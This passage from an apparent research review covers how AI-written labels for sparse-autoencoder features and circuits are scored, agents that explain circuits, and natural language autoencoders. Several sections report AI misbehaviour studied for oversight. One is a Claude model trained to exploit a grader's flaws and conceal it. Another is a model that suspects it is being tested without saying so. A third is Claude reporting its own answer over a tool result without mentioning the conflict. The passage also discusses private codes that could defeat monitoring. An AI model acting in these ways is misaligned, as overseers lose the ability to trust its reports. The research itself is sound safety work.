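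### How much a score depends on the sample

A single feature's score is also less stable than it looks. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored features of two models repeatedly, changing one thing at a time: the body of text, the random draw of active passages, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

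$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

For detection, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other when only the wording changed. It dropped to 0.18 and 0.07, respectively, when the sample of passages changed. The ten features with the highest detection scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

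Averages over many features were much steadier than scores for individual features. In the smaller model, mean detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. Because individual scores vary more, a high score is a poor reason to pick out one particular feature. Small differences between SAE designs are also hard to interpret, since the choices van der Ben and colleagues varied accounted for more of the variance than the design did. They used only one scorer model, so the results don't show how much the choice of scorer adds to the variance.

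### Four measures instead of one

A label can fail in several ways, and a single score doesn't show which. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

- **Clarity**: a model writes passages that fit the label. Do they activate the feature more strongly than random passages do?
- **Responsiveness**: a model rates existing passages for whether they contain the concept in the label. Do those that contain it activate the feature more strongly?
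- **Purity**: are the strong activations reserved for passages with the concept?
- **Faithfulness**: does changing the feature's activation make the target model write about the concept more often?

Clarity and responsiveness are both $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the probability that a passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it. Faithfulness compares the share of outputs containing the concept at the most effective setting, $R_{\max}$, with the share when the feature is off, $R_0$:

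$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\ 0)}{1-R_0}$$

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". The label scores high on responsiveness and purity because the natural passages that activate the feature contain that word. Its clarity score is low because a model asked to write about belts will write about clothing instead of using the expression. Delphi's detection test only uses existing passages, so it could easily miss this problem.

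Puri and colleagues tested Neuronpedia's labels on 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Parkhamchuk and Payne audited. The labels averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness, 0.60 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. The clarity score means that a passage written from the label activated the feature more strongly than a random passage roughly 72% of the time. A faithfulness score of 0.17 would result if steering raised the share of outputs with the concept from 10% to 25%.

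Better prompts and data preparation raised the first three scores to 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. The faithfulness measure may be partly responsible, because it misses features that suppress a concept and doesn't test whether the steered text still makes sense. However, labels based on the tokens a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness of the four methods, at 0.29, so the usual labels also leave out some of a feature's effect on the output.

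An SAE with four times as many features had lower clarity, at 0.29 for Neuronpedia's labels, but Paulo and colleagues found that larger SAEs get higher scores. Both findings could be right, because the features of a larger SAE tend to be narrower. This makes their active passages easier to tell from random text, but it also makes it harder to write a passage precise enough to activate them.

### Labels based on the output

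Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of describing what a feature does to the output. One takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and applies the last steps the target model uses to turn activations into a score for every token:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

One method gives the explainer model the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $\mathbf{w}$, and the explainer writes a description of the feature. The other method sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Both take much less compute than searching a large body of text for passages where the feature is active.

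One feature activates on passages about competition in business and finance, and it promotes tokens about war. Together, the passages and tokens suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which would not be clear from either alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against the output by steering the target model separately with the described feature and two random ones. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so chance accuracy was one third. For one group of Gemma-2 SAE features, the judge was right for 49% of the descriptions written from passages that activate the feature and 55–57% of those written from output tokens. Combining both sources raised this to about 66%, and the combined descriptions were also better at predicting which inputs activate the feature.

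They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, either the output description was more general or the two covered different aspects of the feature. A description can therefore be accurate enough to pass both tests and still leave out part of what the feature does.

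Output tokens also helped with "dead" features, which have no known passages that activate them and therefore no label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from these tokens and activated 62% of the supposedly dead features in one type of SAE and 9% in another. A single token was often enough to activate a feature.

### A notation instead of prose

Prose labels are also inconsistent, so it is hard to notice when two features do the same thing. Boggust and colleagues had the explainer write labels in a small formal language instead, much as the auditors of the GPT-2 XL labels had suggested. A *symbol* stands for an exact string, a *lexeme* for all forms of a word, and a *field* for a category of meaning. The explainer can combine these or restrict them to a context. A feature active on times followed by "p.m." is labeled `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

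These labels were about as accurate as prose and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the output of a Delphi-style prompt. When given different samples of the same feature's activations, the explainer produced an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for an older prose method and 0% for the Delphi-style prompt. This comparison slightly understates the consistency of prose, since two paraphrases with the same meaning count as different.

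In one study, 24 AI experts read a feature's label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus a near miss that shouldn't. They did at least as well with formal labels as with prose labels on 9 of 12 features. One prose label for "expected to" added that the phrase signals anticipation, which misled a participant into treating a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase as a near miss. Participants did better with the prose label for a feature that activates on names of weekdays in full sentences, because the formal label led people to write "Monday" on its own. The study used features with accurate labels in both formats, so it doesn't show how people cope with inaccurate ones.

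The notation can't make a messy feature tidy. For features with many unrelated roles, the result is a long, incoherent list of symbols.

### Testing a feature without a label

A label can score badly because of a problem with either the label or the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by testing the feature without a label. A person or model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to identify the one that doesn't. They can do this by noticing a pattern, even if they would struggle to put it into words.

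The human testers, who were the authors, found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the active passages came from the top tenth of activation strengths. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, although people scored somewhat higher on most features.

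If people can easily find the intruders but the label scores badly, the problem is probably with the label or the scorer. If people can't find the intruders either, the feature may have no pattern visible in its active passages. Running this test on Parkhamchuk and Payne's 27 features would show how many have intruders that people can't find. It wouldn't identify output features, whose passages may have little in common, or show whether any particular label is true.

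The human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection. However, van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable score overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. A stable score can still measure something other than what people find interpretable, so it makes sense to report both fuzzing and detection.

### Labels for an untrained network

Even an accurate label may reveal little about what the target model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pythia language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They either replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size or used a copy of the model saved before training began. They then trained SAEs on these networks, labelled 100 features from each SAE with a Delphi-style pipeline, and scored the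 labels by fuzzing.

At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained network. The gap was larger in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual input to the trained model with fresh random noise, and scores dropped to near chance. So fuzzing does detect whether activations relate consistently to the text, but they can do so even in a network that has learned nothing.

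The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word similarly each time it appears. An SAE can find a direction for the word "Advertisement", and the label "the word Advertisement" will be true and score well. Heap and colleagues found that, at every depth, features of the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference.

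A high label score is evidence that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the feature reflects something the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders on trained models may still find meaningful features. They recommend routinely running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the target model to show how much of the score is due to training.

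Partly random SAEs can also score nearly as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed either the SAE's directions or its activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a causal editing test, compared with 0.72.

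Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Paulo and colleagues score labels by how well they predict the effect of steering, and these scores clearly separated features of a trained SAE from those of a random one. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people have already marked in the pictures. Its scores fell sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, in one case to nearly zero. However, this method requires people to annotate the concepts first, which is work that automatic labelling was supposed to save.

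## AI agents that explain circuits

An explainer model can label a feature from a list of passages, but explaining part of a circuit usually takes experiments. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that chooses its own experiments.

### How the agent works

The system receives a list of the components in a circuit that people have already located, along with 20 example prompts. Most of the components are *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, analyses one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests experiments to distinguish between them.

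The agent can look up which tokens a head attends to, or use the *logit lens* to see which words the head's output makes more likely. It can also test for causal effects with *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons. On average, the agent used 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorts the components into groups by role, using only the written descriptions and evidence.

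One head copies "Mary" to the output in the "Mary and John" task. The agent found that this head attends to whichever person isn't the giver. It then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action, which is close to the published account. It also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its tools could test.

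### Matching the published answers

Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses as an answer key. Two cover the "Mary and John" task, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The others cover comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which box holds which object. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles for that circuit. A match was correct if the original researchers had given that role to the same component.

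The baseline was a *one-shot* system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and described the component in a single pass, with no follow-up experiments. Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts but didn't consistently match them, and the agent did about as well as the baseline.

The extra experiments may have been of little use, or the scoring may have failed to register their benefit. The answer key covers only what a head does in one task, so the agent got no credit for finding that a head stops working when the sentence is about companies. There is weak evidence from SAE features that iteration helps. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, found that a refined label outranked the one-shot label for 64–83% of features, but each one-shot label was ranked against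 four refined ones, so a random ranking would give 80%.

The scoring is also lenient. GPT-5 has to pick from a circuit's published roles, and each circuit has only two to seven. In the circuit for comparing years, all eight attention heads have one role and all four MLPs (blocks of neurons) have the other, so a component's type is enough to identify its role.

### What Claude already knew

Claude may also have seen the published answers during training. Haklay and colleagues gave it no tools or web access and asked what it knew about the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 Small. It named the paper that described the circuit and put 16 of the 18 attention heads in the right groups. It left out two heads that make the correct answer less likely.

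Claude had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of the descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary, though one from the one-shot system used its term "name mover". Someone checking the agent's notes for signs of recognition would probably have missed the problem. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately, and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

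Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it guessed a procedure similar to the published one: link each object to its box, find the box in question, and copy its object to the output. There may be few other plausible ways to do the task, so a description can match the published one even if it isn't based on the experiments.

Some of the published labels are also doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M is labelled a "previous-token" head, but in 150 passages of general text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. That is still far above chance for a long passage, and the label was meant for one task, so the label may be more exaggerated than wrong.

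The analysis of the box-tracking circuit has a bigger problem. It describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. But when Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts, 28 of them attended most to the correct object on fewer than half the prompts. The rates for individual heads ranged from 2% to 90%. One head's output pointed to a wrong object 66% of the time. An agent that described such a head accurately could lose marks for it.

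### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 Small. They mixed each tool's output with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Scores hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially for both systems. If Claude had been reciting the paper, its scores should have stayed high even at α = 1, where nothing real is left.

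It is harder to explain why moderate noise did so little damage. Suppose a head puts 87% of its attention on the name "Ryan". At α = 0.7, about 26% stays on "Ryan" and about 61% moves to a random token. The random token looks more important in this one example, but if the shuffling differs between prompts, only the correct pattern will recur. Claude may have found the pattern by comparing prompts, or it may have known what to look for.

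The experiment shows that Claude's descriptions depend on the results it is given, but can't rule out that Claude needed its memory of the paper to interpret those results. The size of the drop doesn't show whether it did, because Claude was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. It might have followed the scrambled data even while remembering a different answer.

### Swapping components

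Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. One set of a head's weights (KQ) determines where it attends, and another (OV) determines what it copies. The researchers swap each set in turn between two heads and measure how far the model's next-token predictions move, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), as OpenAI did in its causal score:

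$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

They then score a whole grouping by averaging the *silhouette scores* of all heads. A head's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. An average near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative average means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

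| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 ± 0.13 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.08 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.10 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.05 |
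| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 ± 0.02 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but on average worse than the published ones, although the difference was tiny for object colours. Results varied a lot between runs. For acronyms, the agent's average score was slightly below zero, but its best run scored nearly twice as high as the published grouping, so a single run could be misleading. Haklay and colleagues suggest running the agent several times and using the swap score to choose a grouping. Higher scores went with closer agreement with the published groups in four of the five circuits, but there was almost no relationship in Pythia-160M.

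Even the published groups score low, so the check may be missing some real similarities. Two heads in different layers could do the same job on differently encoded information, and swapping them would then break the model.

The swap check's score also doesn't depend on the content of the descriptions. Exchanging the labels "copies the name" and "detects a repeated name" between two groups would leave the score unchanged. The published box-tracking groups score 0.17, even though "value fetcher" is a poor description of many of the heads in the largest group.

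Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the wording of AI-written labels in *ADAG*. Their system groups neurons by the input words that drive them and the output words they promote, then labels each group. A second model tries to predict both sets of words from the label, much as GPT-4 simulated neurons in GPT-2 XL. They compared AI and expert labels on eight hand-picked groups from a circuit that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The AI labels predicted inputs about as well as the expert's (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and outputs better (0.81 against 0.65). However, each AI label was the best of 20 attempts.

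Arora and colleagues also switched groups off. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of the answer "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But a group can have a strong effect even when its label is poor. In a study of a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" cut the rate of harmful answers from 28% to zero. Arora and colleagues think this group is responsible for following instructions in general.

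A simpler method is to give a language model the existing label of every feature in a circuit and ask it to group the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) did this for questions about capitals, and its system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) points out that this approach inherits any errors in the labels.

### Circuits with known answers

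Researchers can also avoid a doubtful or memorised answer key by building the thing to be explained. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions for *FIND*, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. An agent could run each function on inputs it chose and then had to describe the function.

The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed the exceptions. Its scores also depended on how strict the test was. For functions that manipulate text, 82% of the agent's descriptions passed a multiple-choice test, but only 23% of the programs it wrote reproduced the function exactly.

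As with circuits, autonomy did not always help. On functions that respond to a topic, the GPT-4 agent succeeded 56% of the time when it started from scratch, while GPT-4 succeeded 89% of the time in a single pass with a fixed set of examples, two of which were related to the topic. Agents that started from scratch tended to try words like "apple" and "dog" first, which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids.

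FIND treats its functions as black boxes, so it can't test whether an agent understands a circuit's components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can test this. It uses transformers (the type of network behind language models) that other researchers had compiled from small programs, then retrained to have more natural weights while each component kept its role. In one example, the model computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One component detects each "x", and another averages the results.

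The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components, and it leaves out the "Mary and John" task because models may have memorised it. Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and writes code for a causal test. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times in total. They ran it with four models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
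|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category (of five) | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two LLM judges graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with human ones.

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common category for each type of component would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 belong to one category, and 32 of the 43 attention heads belong to another.

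The task scores are also weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because the agent sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs and can guess the task from them. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it found. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it never loaded the model it was explaining.

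The role descriptions are a better test, and the best average on them was 0.59. Khan and colleagues traced most of the failures to validation. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from what the agent had observed, but the tests were less reliable. Human raters gave GPT-5.4's test plans 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini's and 1.24 for Claude's, although the raters often disagreed with each other. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans produced no evidence.

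A test can also run properly without showing whether an explanation is correct. One plan for testing the component that averages the "x" signals was to disable it and see whether the output changed. This would show that the component matters, but not how it works. The component attends evenly to all earlier tokens, but one agent described it as attending mainly to the "x" tokens.

Skipping validation lowered the description scores by only 0.01 to 0.07. This could mean that the first hypotheses were usually as good as the agents could make them, or that the tests were too poor to improve them.

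Agents have similar trouble with causal evidence in other tasks. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents searched for the SAE feature that best matched a given concept. They nearly matched experts at finding features that separate the concept from similar text, but were much worse at finding features that steer the model's output. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found insufficient justification in 23.3% of its checks on agent-written interpretability research, possibly because the agents were repeating work they had memorised.

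Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B. The circuit was published after the reported training cut-offs of the models they tested as explainers. Four of its ten components were decoys that Llama hardly needs, although their outputs point towards the right answer. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best description score on the artificial circuits, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that merely correlate with the answer for causes.

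Claude first proposed that one attention head in this circuit was a main route for carrying the third number to the end of the prompt. Disabling the head had no effect, so Claude rejected the idea and proposed that the head was a backup. Claude then disabled the head together with two stronger ones, and accuracy fell further than when only those two were disabled. In the researchers' own version of this test, accuracy fell from 41% to 12%.

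## Natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns a single activation into a few sentences of text, without running the experiments that circuit agents use to find out what a component does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic has used it in safety checks on Claude models before releasing them.

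### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets. The *reconstructor* receives only these snippets and estimates the original activation from them.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

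$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, as in ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

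$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An NLA that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Neither formula includes the passage the target model was reading or any measure of whether the sentences in $z$ are true. A false sentence gets the same reward as a true one if the reconstructor does equally well with it. The text doesn't have to be readable either. In some early runs, it turned into gibberish while the FVE went up.

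Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid gibberish mainly through how they start training. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn to convert between activations and these guesses, which brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the guesses, which keeps the text fluent but doesn't ensure that it's true.

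### Replies in Russian and a rigged tool

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where Claude replied in Russian, the NLA's text described the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt reached the word "vodka". Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the NLA's text repeatedly named the language Claude was about to use and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

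The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They later found such examples. This supports the NLA's account, although only retraining Claude without those examples would show that they caused its replies.

In another case, Claude had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA, Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and used that answer instead. To check this, the researchers drew a circuit diagram like those of Ameisen and colleagues. In the diagram, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

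Researchers can also test the text causally. In the rhyming couplet that Claude planned to end with "rabbit", they edited the NLA's text to be about a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

These checks confirm much of what the NLA produced, but researchers may not have needed it to find the answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Both models put the precomputed answer first in all ten attempts. Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 in three. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing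 easier.

NLAs did help in a harder test, in which an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained that version to exploit known flaws in the model that graded its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools.

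### Themes and details

The same NLA also makes false claims. In explaining a passage about Korean historical records, it wrote that the passage cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split such explanations into claims and compare them with the original text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage.

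The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier positions. They therefore read the NLA's explanations for themes and give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs. SAE features generally agreed with the explanations, though they tend to be too broad to confirm a specific detail.

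Repetition of a claim across neighbouring activations is still weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Neighbouring activations have a lot in common, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so it could make the same mistake each time.

The reconstructor provides another check. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

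### Unsupported but informative

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One LLM judge compared each explanation with the source text. In a separate test, the judge saw only the explanation and answered multiple-choice questions, with 2 to 14 options, about features of the source such as its topic, sentiment, language or tense.

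| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

An explanation can be mostly wrong and still useful because many of the classification questions don't depend on the details it gets wrong. One source text gives a performer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offers three different real names, all wrong. Each counts as an error, but a reader can still tell that the text is in English and gives someone's real name.

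The explanations also contain more than the general topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar sources that give opposite answers to the same question, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without an explanation, the judge could only guess. With an explanation from late in training, the judge's typical probability for the right answer rose from 50% to roughly 68–82%, depending on the model.

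A claim that the source doesn't support may still be true of the model. The judge has access only to the text before the activation, and a model processing a passage about Korean history might well represent a king whom the passage hasn't named. "The passage mentions King Sejong" would then be false but still informative about the activation. Conversely, the verbalizer might correctly infer a detail from the theme even though the activation doesn't contain it.

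Lek and colleagues also exclude predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation, so the claim about a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as neither an error nor a success. Their 76–93% is therefore an error rate for descriptions of the input. It doesn't measure how often an NLA is wrong about a model's plans or reasons, which are what most people would want to learn from it.

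However, an invented detail is not necessarily a hidden thought. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from the Qwen NLA and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is insensitive, since in a related control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if it missed three-quarters of the claims that matter, those claims would still make up less than 10% of the total.

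Dingeto also trained simple classifiers directly on the activations, and these recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general gist. Many of the details were probably never in the activations, so the verbalizer filled them in. The target model may still have access to those details, since it can attend to earlier tokens.

### Does more training help?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with more training. They had thought it might fall, because true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. When Lek and colleagues reran the method on three open models, confabulation got worse. Late in training, the rate of unsupported claims and the share of text they took up had risen by as much as 11 percentage points.

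Lek and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index of confabulation and writing defects. This is weak evidence that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because the FVE rises throughout training and will correlate with anything else that rises. In addition, half of the index measures writing defects, which Anthropic also found getting worse.

Both groups could be right about their own systems. Anthropic tracked NLAs for Claude models, while the reruns used much smaller models, different passages and a different judge. Among the released NLAs, the two for the larger models had the lowest error rates. Model size may therefore matter, but four models are too few to tell. Running the same judge on saved versions of both sets of NLAs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement.

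The guesses used at the start of training also affect how plausible the final claims are. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that varied these guesses. With ordinary guesses, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. With deliberately false guesses written by Claude, only 0.7% of the final claims were plausible, yet the FVE was almost the same (0.68, compared with 0.70 for ordinary guesses).

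In another run, the experimenters ended every guess with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. A sentence that never changes wastes space because it can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, whereas a false statement can help if it varies with the input. Claude's false guesses also usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the part of an explanation about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction. The experimenters used one small model and less training data than Anthropic did, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

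### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. Their example is an explanation that lists words which trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then describes the model's purpose as breaking bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the stated purpose with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the reconstruction score.

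One objection is that the descriptive words must matter, because editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed Claude's output. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that adding the difference to the model then tested what the activation does. This intervention provided the evidence, which a high FVE would not have done. I think of this as a distinction between text that leads the reconstructor to the right activation and text that accurately describes that activation.

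The argument is about the score and doesn't show that the explanations are false. Researchers can test many of them in other ways, but such tests are hardest to run where people most want to use NLAs, for example to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's text for any of them mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never voiced any suspicion. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that activations that merely represent artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

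Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it. When the reconstructor compared an activation with its own explanation and with explanations of activations from other conversations, it selected the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is 1.5 standard errors above chance.

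This second result may look worse than it is, because Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own text as the true account. If many of the text's claims were already false, as Lek and colleagues' figures suggest, some edits will have replaced one false claim with another.

An NLA could also identify activations through a private code, in which ordinary words have meanings that only the reconstructor has learned. The released systems show little sign of this. Paraphrasing Anthropic's explanations or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, and Denamganaï found a similarly small effect. But Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks, so the method doesn't rule them out.

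### Changing the reward

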